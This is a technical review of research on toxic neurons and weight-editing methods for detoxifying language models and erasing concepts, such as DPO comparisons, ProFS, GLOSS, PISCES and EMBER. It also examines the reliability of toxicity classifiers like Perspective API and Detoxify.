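Yang and colleagues write that the four groups' combined effects replicate DPO. This is roughly right for toxicity, since patching all four gave 121 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 117 percent in Mistral, 94 percent in Gemma and 85 percent in Llama. They suggest that patching all four can exceed DPO because it leaves out the neurons that DPO made more toxic. Patching those neurons instead raised toxicity, as expected.

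But the patched models differ from the trained ones in other ways. Patching lowered F1 by 5 to 12 percent, while DPO changed it by less than 2 percent. DPO roughly doubled perplexity in Llama, from 7 to 15, but patching left it almost unchanged in all four models. This stability is surprising, because patching holds more than half of all neurons at constant values, whatever the input. F1 may have dropped because these neurons can no longer adapt to the text.

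Patching also can't show where the training's effect originates. A neuron's coefficient depends on the residual stream it receives, so changes in the attention layers could cause some of the shifts.

The effects of different groups are also not additive. In Mistral, patching the 256 toxic neurons reproduced 16.5 percent of DPO's effect, but patching the roughly 71,000 neurons in the top row of the groups table reproduced only 1.6 percent. The shares of 2.5 to 24 percent are therefore results of one particular intervention, and we shouldn't read them as the fraction of toxicity these neurons carry.

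### Small changes to many neurons

Yang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect without using any values from the trained model. They took the 55 percent of neurons most closely aligned with the probe, in either direction, and changed each coefficient by 1 percent:

m′ = m − 0.01|m| if the value vector points towards toxicity

m′ = m + 0.01|m| if it points away

Both rules reduce the neuron's contribution along the probe. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, as low as or lower than with DPO in every model. But F1 again fell, this time by 5 to 13 percent.

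Such small changes can matter because they all have the same sign along the probe. If 50,000 neurons make equally large changes with the same sign, the total is 50,000 times a single change. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the total would typically be about 224 times a single change (the square root of 50,000).

The method also worked without a probe. Yang and colleagues averaged the embeddings of five swear words and subtracted the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". Using this direction on 60 percent of neurons brought toxicity close to or below its level after DPO in all four models. This supports the idea that directions in the vocabulary have meaning inside the network, even though reading individual neurons explains little of DPO's effect.

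The four-group scheme depends on treating toxicity as one direction. When Yang and colleagues replaced the probe in GPT-2 with three SVD directions, most value vectors pointed towards toxicity along some directions and away from it along others, so their neurons no longer fit clearly into one group.

### Switching off toxic neurons

To test toxic neurons by ablation, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, ranked value vectors by their similarity to a probe and set the coefficients of the top 500 to zero while the model generated text. The average toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Alibaba's small Qwen3-0.6B. The GPT-2 figure matches the 0.08 drop Yang and colleagues got by patching 256 neurons.

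Duan and colleagues also looked at what happens when the sign of a coefficient changes. They took the vectors with the lowest similarity to the probe, calling these vectors non-toxic, and read both ends of their token lists. In Qwen3, the top of one such list contains fragments like "mia" and "zym", while the bottom is full of swear words. With a negative coefficient, this neuron promotes the swear words. Yang and colleagues also give one of the GPT-2 examples, neuron 1307 in layer 11, as a vector with toxic tokens at the bottom.

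"Non-toxic" is a misleading name for these vectors. They have the lowest similarity to the probe, so they point away from it more strongly than any others, and we would expect toxic words at the bottom of their lists. A neutral vector, with a similarity near zero, would have no toxic words at either end. The examples still show that a search for toxic neurons has to cover both ends of the list.

In another experiment, Duan and colleagues set the signs of the coefficients so that the neurons pushed away from the probe, and toxicity in Qwen3 fell almost to zero. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because changing so many signs could have turned the output into nonsense.

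### Toxic vectors that work in several languages

Li and colleagues studied mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters and 196,608 feed-forward neurons. They trained it with DPO on Lee and colleagues' English preference pairs, then tested it in 17 languages by sampling 25 continuations per prompt. The probability that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8 to 3.9 percent on average, but perplexity rose from 18.7 to 23.7. Training on English also reduced toxicity in other languages for BLOOM, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Aya-23.

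To explain this, they took the 100 value vectors in mGPT closest to an English toxicity probe. On toxic English prompts, 36 of these had a positive average coefficient. Many of the vectors' token lists combine words for one concept from several languages. For instance, one vector in layer 13 promotes words for propaganda, corruption and fraud in English, Russian and other languages.

The neurons also respond to prompts in many languages, and their average coefficients fell in every language after the English training. When Li and colleagues added a negative number to all 36 coefficients, average toxicity across the 17 languages dropped from 0.175 to 0.032.

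This is strong evidence that one set of vectors can influence toxicity in many languages. It doesn't establish that DPO reduces toxicity through these 36 neurons, because Li and colleagues, unlike Yang and colleagues, didn't set the neurons to their post-training values. Given the results in other models, smaller shifts in many other neurons probably contribute too.

The transfer also depends on how similarly the model represents two languages. Li and colleagues tested whether they could match a sentence with its English translation by comparing mGPT's internal vectors. Toxicity fell more in languages where this matching worked better (a correlation of 0.73). It fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech.

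Not all of the 36 vectors are toxic in the ordinary sense. Another vector in layer 13 mostly promotes words for "woman", "girl" and "female" in about ten languages, along with a few words for sex. Suppressing it might lower a toxicity score partly by making the model write less about women.

### Why subtraction has a larger effect than ablation

Lowering 36 coefficients in mGPT cut toxicity by over 80 percent, and subtracting one vector in GPT-2 cut it by a third, yet switching off 500 neurons achieved little. The models and scoring methods differ, but the main reason is probably that these interventions remove very different amounts. If a neuron has the coefficient m and the value vector v, then

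- ablation changes the residual stream by −mv;
- adding a number γ to the coefficient changes it by γv;
- subtracting the vector directly changes it by −αv.

The effect of ablating a neuron depends on its coefficient, unlike the effect of subtracting a fixed multiple of its value vector v. If the coefficient is 0.2, ablation removes 0.2v, a hundredth of what subtracting 20v removes. If the coefficient is −0.1, ablation adds 0.1v and makes the text slightly more toxic. This is common, since 64 of the 100 vectors closest to the probe in mGPT had no positive average coefficient, even on toxic prompts.

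Adding a fixed negative number to a coefficient, or subtracting a vector everywhere, is steering. It can push the model far past the point where the neuron contributes nothing, and also counteracts whatever other neurons and attention layers add in the same direction. A toxic value vector can therefore be an effective steering vector even if its own neuron causes little of the model's toxicity. Ablation is the more relevant test of the neuron's own contribution.

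### Reconstruction or self-repair

Ablation can also underestimate a neuron's contribution if the rest of the model compensates. Duan and colleagues argue that the remaining vectors can reconstruct the toxic content, and they use this to motivate an editing method that removes a whole toxic subspace. Reconstruction is possible in principle, because GPT-2 Medium's residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and the nearly 98,000 value vectors left after the ablation are more than enough to form any direction in it. But the small drop in toxicity doesn't show that the model reconstructs the content in response to the ablation, since the other neurons may have been contributing to toxicity all along.

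A different explanation is self-repair by later layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

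In most cases, removing a layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though damage to one layer should also disrupt the layers after it. Removing an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70 percent of the loss, so removing a layer that had added 10 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 3.

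Self-repair could affect the toxicity experiments, because several of the toxic vectors in GPT-2 Medium are in layers 12 to 19 of 24, and later layers could compensate for them. The 70 percent figure doesn't apply here, though, because McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and measured factual recall. A few hundred weakly active neurons may not provoke the same response.

Newer models may also correct changes one layer later. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer tended to partly reverse the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling a layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When the output was removed, the next layer sometimes wrote in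 the direction of the missing output, mostly in the early layers.

GPT-2 did not show this pattern. That could help explain why patching toxic neurons had the largest effect in GPT-2, but so could the different shares of neurons patched, and Mistral's 16.5 percent doesn't fit well. The correction also almost completely reversed some directions and strengthened others, and nobody has checked which of these happens to toxic directions. If the next layer reverses them, steering in the middle of such a model would need larger vectors than steering at the last layer.

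The better-supported explanation seems to be that many other neurons also contribute. Yang and colleagues observed changes in toxicity across about half of all neurons, and even in GPT-2, where neighbouring layers don't correct each other, the 256 neurons reproduced less than a quarter of the training's effect. However, patching all four groups also holds many neurons in later layers fixed, which stops them from compensating. The larger effect of patching more neurons could therefore come partly from preventing self-repair. A direct test would switch off the toxic neurons twice, once normally and once with the outputs of all later layers held at their original values. If the scores of toxic words fell much more in the second run, self-repair would be offsetting part of the neurons' contribution.

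## Removing concepts and toxic directions from feed-forward weights

If many neurons each add a little toxicity, most of it remains after the most toxic ones are switched off. Researchers can instead edit the weights to remove a toxic direction from every value vector in a layer, so that no combination of the layer's neurons can add anything in that direction. The change is permanent and adds no computation when the model runs. Related edits can erase a whole topic, such as Harry Potter, from a model.

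### Projecting out a direction

Let u be a direction of length 1 and v a value vector. The dot product u · v measures how far v extends along u, so subtracting (u · v)u from v leaves a vector at right angles to u. This operation is an orthogonal projection. To remove several directions from all the value vectors at once, researchers compute

W_clean = (I − P)W, with P = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + … + uᵣuᵣᵀ

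Here the columns of W are the value vectors, I is the identity matrix, and u₁ to uᵣ are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other.

Suppose the toxic direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a neuron has the value vector (2, 1). Their dot product is 2, so the part of the value vector along the toxic direction is (1.2, 1.6). The projection removes that part and leaves (0.8, −0.6). Another neuron has the value vector (−3, −4), which points directly away from the toxic direction, so the projection turns it into (0, 0). The edit therefore also removes contributions that would have made the text less toxic.

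After the edit, no value vector has a component along u. The layer's output is a weighted sum of these vectors, so it has no component along u either, whatever the coefficients are. The edit therefore doesn't require knowing which neurons have negative coefficients, and the same formula applies to gated layers. But attention layers and token embeddings can still add a component along u, and the edit reduces toxicity only if the edited layers had been adding more of it along u than they removed.

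### Finding the directions from pairs of sentences

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, introduced a projection method called ProFS. They took pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts from the dataset that Lee and colleagues had made for preference training, usually 500 pairs. For each layer from about the middle of the model upwards, ProFS works as follows:

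1. Run the model on both texts of each pair and record one vector per text. Subtract the non-toxic vector from the toxic one, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix T.
2. Average the non-toxic vectors to get μ, and project this direction out of every row of T.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to T and keep the leading directions, two for GPT-2 Medium and ten for larger models.
4. Project these directions out of the layer's value vectors.

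The subtraction in the first step cancels what the two texts share, such as their topic. It doesn't fully cancel μ, because one text can contain more of it than the other. In layer 14 of GPT-2 Medium, the top tokens of μ are commas, "and", "the" and other tokens that occur in almost any text.

Leaving μ in the edit made GPT-2 write nonsense and raised its perplexity from 29.7 to 94.9. Removing μ first raised it only to 32.5. The model that wrote nonsense still had a lower toxicity score than the properly edited one, 9.9 percent compared with 26.8 percent. Gibberish contains few recognisable insults, so a low toxicity score is meaningful only if the model can still write coherent text.

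Vocabulary projection gives some idea of what the edit removes. In the same layer, the top tokens of the first two singular directions are mostly swear words. The top tokens of the third include "disclaimer" and "Opinion", and those of the fourth include "globalization" and "continent". Removing two directions therefore seems right for GPT-2, but when ProFS removes ten directions from larger models, it may also remove some ordinary topics.

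The table compares ProFS with DPO in GPT-2 Medium. The figures are average toxicity scores from Detoxify, in percent, over three runs.

| Training pairs | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 47.9 | 40.7 |
| 50 | 47.4 | 30.6 |
| 500 | 37.6 | 26.8 |
| 500, half with swapped labels | 51.4 | 28.2 |
| 1,000 | 37.6 | 26.6 |

ProFS needs fewer examples. With 500 pairs it also took 16 seconds on one graphics card, while DPO took 187. But DPO is usually trained on far more data. Lee and colleagues, who had the whole dataset available, reduced toxicity by 54 percent with DPO, compared with 44 percent for ProFS here. The two studies used different classifiers, so we can't tell from these figures which method is stronger, but DPO can probably do better than the table shows.

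DPO also barely changed perplexity. A third method, DExperts, adjusts each prediction using two additional models. It cut toxicity to 13.9 percent, but its text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 26.4 under a larger GPT-2, compared with 19.0 for ProFS and 18.5 for the unedited model.

ProFS is robust to swapped labels because the singular directions depend only on TᵀT, the sum of ttᵀ over all rows t of T. Swapping the two texts of a pair turns t into −t, and (−t)(−t)ᵀ equals ttᵀ. The scores still change slightly, because swapping changes which texts go into μ.

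ProFS thus finds an axis that separates the two kinds of text without identifying which end is toxic. Removing the axis doesn't require that information, so ProFS is protected against swapped labels within pairs. DPO needs labels that show which text to prefer, and when half of them are wrong, they contain no information about this. ProFS is not protected against other labelling errors. If the texts in many pairs differed mainly in formality, it would remove formality.

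The effect depends on the choice of layers. The result of 26.8 percent comes from editing layers 15 to 24, while editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.6 percent. Perhaps those earlier layers had on balance been pushing the output away from toxicity along the removed directions, or the directions found there had little to do with toxicity.

Uppaal and colleagues also describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step. In a simplified model with one weight matrix, they show that DPO's first update contains the toxic directions plus noise that averages out as the number of examples grows. In GPT-2, the first DPO gradients overlapped with the ProFS directions much more than random matrices did, especially in later layers. These results support the link only for the start of DPO training, which takes many steps.

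### One toxic subspace for all layers

Duan and colleagues argue that estimating a separate subspace for each layer is unreliable. Using 500 pairs, they extracted the leading direction from every layer of Qwen3-0.6B. The direction's top tokens were mostly swear words in layers 21 and 22, but in layer 27 they included "Conference" and "Broadcasting", so projecting out that layer's direction would remove something other than toxicity.

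Their method, GLOSS, pools the directions from all layers and discards those that don't look toxic:

1. In each layer, subtract the feed-forward outputs for non-toxic texts from those for toxic texts, centre the differences, and use singular value decomposition to get candidate directions.
2. Project each candidate onto the vocabulary and calculate what share of its top tokens is on a list of bad words.
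3. Keep the candidates whose share is more than one or two standard deviations above the average.
4. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors, to combine the remaining candidates into one small subspace.
5. Project this subspace out of the value vectors in every layer from a chosen depth upwards.

In six models, the final subspace had between 5 and 14 dimensions. For Qwen3-8B it had 8, out of 4,096 in the residual stream.

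The ranking in step 2 may discard some useful candidates because it counts only top tokens. Singular value decomposition doesn't fix the sign of a direction, so the swear words could just as easily be at the bottom of the token list.

Duan and colleagues took a toxic direction from layer 20 of Qwen3-0.6B and added 100 times this vector to the average residual stream in the first and last layers. The top tokens became swear words in both, which they took as evidence that layers share toxic directions. But this would happen in any layer, because vocabulary projection is linear, so the new scores are the old ones plus 100 times the direction's own scores. The directions extracted from layers 20 and 21 were nearly identical, which is more convincing evidence.

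The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Toxicity is the Detoxify score on the difficult prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Consistency measures how similar the model's word choice is to that of a Wikipedia text on the same subject.

| Change to Qwen3-8B | Toxicity | Perplexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 10.60 | 0.436 |
| DPO, 2,000 pairs | 0.392 | 11.28 | 0.422 |
| ProFS | 0.317 | 12.47 | 0.412 |
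| GLOSS | 0.253 | 11.38 | 0.417 |
| GLOSS without ranking | 0.298 | 15.24 | 0.323 |
| Random subspace | 0.462 | 13.83 | 0.356 |

GLOSS cut toxicity by 44 percent and raised perplexity by 7 percent, while ProFS cut toxicity by 30 percent and raised perplexity by 18 percent. The difference in toxicity was much smaller in some other models, with scores of 0.214 for GLOSS and 0.227 for ProFS in Qwen3-14B, and 0.228 and 0.231 in Gemma 2 9B. Asking Qwen3-8B to check and regenerate its own answers gave a toxicity score of 0.243, slightly better than GLOSS, without changing the weights.

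The random subspace had as many dimensions as the toxic subspace and was orthogonal to it. Removing the random subspace made the model worse at predicting text but no less toxic, so the drop in toxicity under GLOSS isn't just a side effect of damaging the model. Many of the earlier toxicity experiments lacked this kind of control.

Removing eight random directions raised perplexity by 30 percent, four times as much as GLOSS did. This is surprisingly large, because eight random directions out of 4,096 should account for only about 0.2 percent of a value vector's squared length. The cause is unclear, so the perplexity comparison with this control needs some caution.

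Dropping the ranking step made toxicity somewhat worse and perplexity much worse. The bad-word list seems to help mainly by preventing the edit from removing directions the model needs for ordinary text. In Qwen3-14B, however, dropping the ranking step raised perplexity only from 10.14 to 10.37.

Perplexity also doesn't measure all of the harm from editing. In Qwen3-14B, GLOSS raised perplexity by only 5 percent, but consistency fell from 0.486 to 0.378. DPO lowered consistency less, to 0.432, with a toxicity of 0.292. In one sample, the edited Qwen3-8B responded to a rude prompt by repeating, until the text ended, that it wasn't interested in your business. This response had a toxicity score of 0.012.

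GLOSS also needed more data in Qwen3-8B than ProFS did in GPT-2. With 50 pairs, toxicity fell only to 0.428. It fell to 0.326 with 200 pairs, and using more than 500 hardly lowered it further.

### Recognising and producing toxic text

An edit should stop a model from writing insults but leave it able to recognise them, because a model that can't recognise an insult will struggle to respond to one sensibly. In one example, after Uppaal and colleagues edited Mistral 7B with ProFS, the model could still explain the history of a swear word.

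Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, in *Redefining Experts*, criticise methods that suppress neurons that are active on toxic text. Such neurons may help the model recognise toxicity rather than produce it. Setting them to zero in LLaMA-2 7B eliminated toxic output but raised perplexity from 6 to over 43,000. This shows that the neurons were essential for ordinary text, but not that they detect toxicity.

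Their own method, EigenShift, leaves all the feed-forward weights unchanged and edits the unembedding matrix E. It first applies singular value decomposition:

E = UΣVᵀ

The rows of Vᵀ are directions in the final residual stream, and Σ sets how strongly each one affects the token scores. The researchers let the model write text, used a classifier to mark toxic tokens, and looked at the residual stream h just before each token. For each direction vᵢ, they computed

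Δᵢ = average of vᵢ · h before toxic tokens − average of vᵢ · h before non-toxic tokens

They then multiplied the strength of the directions with the highest Δᵢ by a number α below 1. Setting α = 0 projects those directions out of the final residual stream. Unlike ProFS and GLOSS, the method therefore also affects the attention layers' contributions.

In LLaMA-2 7B, EigenShift reduced toxicity from 11.1 to 4.7 percent but raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.8 when α was set to 0 for 1,024 directions, a number equal to a quarter of the residual stream's dimensions. Removing 41 directions reduced toxicity only to 9.4 percent. By comparison, GLOSS removes seven directions from Llama 3.1 8B. EigenShift's decomposition sorts directions by their effect on all token scores, so there is no particular reason for any one of them to align with toxicity.

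The reduction in toxicity varies between models. In Falcon 7B, toxicity fell from 9.7 to 3.2 percent, while perplexity rose only slightly, from 9.0 to 9.3. In GPT-2 XL, toxicity barely changed, falling from 8.8 to 8.0 percent.

Accuracy on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most three percentage points in the five models tested. These subjects don't test whether a model can identify toxic text. The edit doesn't change the model's internal processing, so the model should still recognize toxic text internally. However, any answer it gives about toxicity still has to pass through the edited matrix.

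### Erasing a concept from selected value vectors

Besides a broad property like toxicity, developers may want to remove a model's knowledge of a specific subject, for example to protect a copyright. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* presents PISCES, a method that splits value vectors into sparse-autoencoder features and rewrites only the vectors that contain the target concept, rather than projecting the same directions out of every vector.

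The autoencoders come from earlier research that had trained them on the outputs of feed-forward layers. These outputs are sums of value vectors, so the researchers argue that the same autoencoder can also split a single value vector. The edit has four steps:

1. Project every feature onto the vocabulary and select those whose top or bottom tokens are about the concept. A person then checks the selection.
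2. For each selected feature, measure how strongly it is present in every value vector and note the maximum.
3. Choose the value vectors in which its strength is at least a set fraction of this maximum.
4. In these vectors, set the feature to a negative value, rebuild the vector from its features, and put it back into the model.

The negative value in the last step does more than remove the concept. For example, if a neuron that is active on text about Harry Potter raises the score of "Hogwarts", the edited neuron may lower that score, much as steering against the concept would. The researchers also leave most value vectors unchanged, because rebuilding a vector introduces a small error, and many such errors could damage the model.

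PISCES was tested on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and uranium. A judge model marked the answers to 50 open questions about each concept and to questions about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the target was Harry Potter. For the relearning test, the edited model was trained on text about the concept, with passages containing the answers filtered out, and then asked the original questions again. If accuracy recovers, the edit probably suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

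The table compares PISCES with two methods that retrain the model. RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for text about the concept towards random vectors, and ELM trains a small set of added weights to change the output. All figures are percentages of the original model's performance.

| Model and method | Target concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
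| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |

PISCES and RMU performed about equally in Llama before relearning, which then almost eliminated RMU's effect. This result is the best argument for editing the vectors directly. In Gemma, PISCES also did less damage than RMU to knowledge of similar subjects. MEMIT, which edits individual facts in the weights, resisted relearning about as well as PISCES in Gemma (52.1 percent), but it reduced the model's MMLU performance to 57 percent of the original.

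Even with PISCES, half to two-thirds of the original accuracy came back, so a large part of the knowledge must have survived or been easy to rebuild. The method also depends on good features. Erasure worked best for concepts such as golf and baseball, whose features had clear token lists that matched the concept, and worse for uranium, which lacked such features. Across the eleven concepts, remaining accuracy tended to be lower when the features matched the concept more closely (correlation −0.72). Erasing concepts that required editing more features tended to reduce MMLU scores more.

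### Editing the token embeddings as well

Some of the surviving knowledge may be in the token embeddings, which PISCES leaves unchanged. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) introduces EMBER, a method for editing these embeddings that can be used alone or with other edits.

EMBER starts with 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones, and collects the embeddings of all the tokens in them. It approximates these embeddings as a product ZY, as Shafran and colleagues did with neuron coefficients, so that Y specifies how much of each direction in Z a token contains. Each direction keeps only the 1 percent of tokens with the largest amounts. The method then selects directions that belong mainly to tokens found only in the concept sentences, and a language model checks that these tokens fit the concept. Finally, it changes the embedding e of each affected token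 t to

e − δ Σᵢ Yᵢₜzᵢ

where the sum runs over the selected directions zᵢ. With δ = 1, this subtracts exactly the part that the approximation attributes to the concept. Larger values often worked better.

Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 concepts using multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. This is a harder test of erasure than open questions, because a model that no longer produces an answer may still pick it from a list. They left PISCES out of their main comparison because it suppresses the model's answers to open questions but does poorly at erasing concepts in the multiple-choice test. This suggests that the low scores PISCES achieved above partly reflect suppressed output rather than lost knowledge.

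The next table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly. CRISP, another retraining method, suppresses sparse-autoencoder features that are active on text about the concept. Factorisation uses the method of Shafran and colleagues to find groups of neurons, then projects the resulting directions out of the feed-forward weights.

| Method | Target concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Target after relearning |
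|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 92.4 | 65.0 | not applicable |
| RMU | 22.8 | 78.0 | 62.2 | 70 |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2 | 81.6 | 62.0 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76.6 | 59.3 | 76 |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9 | 79.2 | 60.4 | 52 |
| Factorisation and EMBER | 29.1 | 76.4 | 60.4 | 35 |

Adding EMBER made relearning much less effective. The combination with factorisation regained only 6 points and stayed fairly close to chance. The gains were smaller in Gemma 2 2B, where adding EMBER lowered accuracy after relearning from 56 to 47 percent for RMU and from 55 to 42 percent for CRISP. On open questions, EMBER sometimes weakened the erasure. In Llama, for instance, it raised accuracy on the target concept from 4.2 to 8.1 percent for RMU and from 4.8 to 10.8 percent for CRISP. The settings had been tuned for multiple-choice questions, which may explain this.

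EMBER alone cut Llama's accuracy from 84.4 to 45.8 percent, although it changed at most 174 token embeddings per concept. Replacing the same embeddings with the average embedding, which should hide the words completely, cut accuracy only to 69.6 percent, and replacing them with random noise cut it to 76.9 percent. The direction of the edit therefore matters, and not only whether the model can still recognise the words. But because δ can be larger than 1, EMBER may also push the embeddings past neutral and push the model towards wrong answers, so the drop in accuracy doesn't establish that the knowledge itself is gone.

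The side effects mostly involve words closely tied to the erased concept. After Suslik and colleagues erased Valentine's Day from Llama with factorisation and EMBER, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it defined "romance" as a musical style and got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic film. After Harry Potter was erased from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry.

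EMBER edits only tokens found in English text, so the same concept may remain accessible in other languages. It also leaves the unembedding matrix unchanged, because in early experiments even small changes to it severely damaged the model's writing. The original Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so someone with the edited weights could undo the embedding edits by copying the intact unembedding matrix into the embedding layer.

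## How far the toxicity results can be trusted

Most of the toxicity results depend on scores from an automatic classifier, usually Perspective API or Detoxify, for 10 or 20 tokens of generated text. If the classifier scores a news report as abusive or a politely worded insult as harmless, an edit can lower the score without making the text less hostile. The usual checks for side effects are also automatic and can miss damage to a model's other abilities.

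### A classifier that changed without notice

Perspective API runs on the servers of Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, so researchers can't keep a copy of the version they used. Jigsaw has retrained the classifier over the years without announcing every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring *RealToxicityPrompts*, which Gehman and colleagues had scored in 2020. By February 2023, the number of prompts with a toxicity score above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, and the number of full sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale had fallen from 25,000 to 5,228.

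Model rankings changed too. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text from the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then only about six months old. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, although its text hadn't changed. For UDDIA, a detoxification method, the average worst score among 25 continuations fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent within months of publication. The scores of competing methods didn't all fall by the same proportion, so a new method could look better than an old one just because its developers had scored it later.

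This problem mostly doesn't affect comparisons of one model before and after an edit, as long as researchers score both sets of text at the same time. The size of the reduction may still depend on the version. Scores for threats changed about twice as much as scores for profanity between 2020 and 2023, so the large drop in threats that Geva and colleagues got with their ten polite vectors might differ under another version.

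Comparisons between studies are much less reliable, even when they use the same classifier. On the hardest prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, the unedited GPT-2 Medium had an average Detoxify score of 0.480 in Uppaal and colleagues' experiments and 0.545 in Yang and colleagues' experiments. This gap, which may be due to differences in the length or sampling of the continuations, is almost as large as the 0.08 drop from switching off 500 toxic neurons.

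Jigsaw will close Perspective API after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and accepted new requests for access only until February. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat the measurements of Geva and colleagues or Lee and colleagues with the original classifier. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so other researchers can compare a new classifier with the old one. Studies that used Detoxify are easier to repeat, because anyone can download it and keep a fixed version.

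### What the scores measure

A toxicity score can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API and found problems, starting with its definition of toxicity. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions for the people who labelled the training data required only one of the two.

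The scores are also hard to interpret as probabilities, although Gehman and colleagues treated them that way. Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70 percent chance of toxicity in such a dataset, it would mean a chance of about 21 percent in a sample where one text in ten is toxic. A threshold of 0.5 therefore corresponds to different probabilities in datasets with different shares of toxic text.

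Perspective's agreement with human judgement can be poor. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective with human labels for incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Perspective's F1 was at most 0.33 at every threshold they chose. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that Perspective flagged. Incivility is not quite the same as toxicity, so some disagreement is expected, but a score this low means the classifier is a poor substitute for human coders on that task.

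Other errors affect particular groups of people. In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores. Later studies found that Perspective flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often and misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A classifier with this weakness would give a Hindi model's abusive output low scores before any edit, so it would miss most of the improvement afterwards.

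Detoxify has some of the same problems. Its developers trained it on data from three Jigsaw competitions. Its documentation warns that it rates profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author" and warns of bias against vulnerable minorities.

Sample texts from Duan and colleagues show how this can affect the evaluation of an edit. One prompt begins a report in which a woman accuses a man of having "shoved his hand" somewhere. The unedited Llama 3.1 8B continued with an account of sexual assault and a lawsuit, which Detoxify scored at 0.879. After GLOSS removed the toxic subspace, the man in the continuation had gone through the contents of a bag, and the score fell to 0.121. In the edited Qwen3-4B's continuation, he had reached into the woman's chest and pulled out a heart, which scored 0.002. An account of an assault isn't abusive towards the reader or the victim.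 Here the edits changed the reported events, and the lower scores made this count as an improvement.

Shaik and colleagues present a similar change as a success. Their original model wrote about an alleged rape, and the edited model wrote about an alleged assault. They say the new sentence keeps the original intent, but the difference would be important to a journalist or a lawyer.

Removing a toxic direction could also make it harder for a model to write about certain people. In Llama 3.1 8B, the second direction that GLOSS removes has "male" and "female" among its top tokens, along with sexual terms. The second direction in GPT-J 6B includes "males" and "Females". These words may appear because the toxic training sentences were often about sex, but the projection removes the whole direction, including its ordinary uses.

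Filtering training data provides a precedent. Hartmann and colleagues cite Welbl and colleagues (2021) as an example of developers at Google and DeepMind using Perspective to discard toxic text before training. They also cite Xu and colleagues (2021) for evidence that such filters remove a disproportionate amount of text by or about minority groups. Models trained on the remaining text then handle such language less well. Whether editing value vectors has the same effect is unknown, and measuring perplexity on Wikipedia articles would be unlikely to reveal it.

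### Selecting and judging by the same words

Many editing methods use swear words to choose what to edit, and the classifier that scores the results is also sensitive to them. GLOSS relies on a list of bad words, and Yang and colleagues built one of their directions from five swear words. An edit like this would still lower the toxicity score if it only replaced vulgar insults with milder ones.

One Qwen3-14B sample comes close to this. The prompt begins "Get your head out of your", and the unedited model completed the phrase with a vulgar word. The edited model wrote "your posterior and get to work!" and attributed the line to a queen of the elves. The score dropped from 0.855 to 0.011, although the speaker is still telling someone off.

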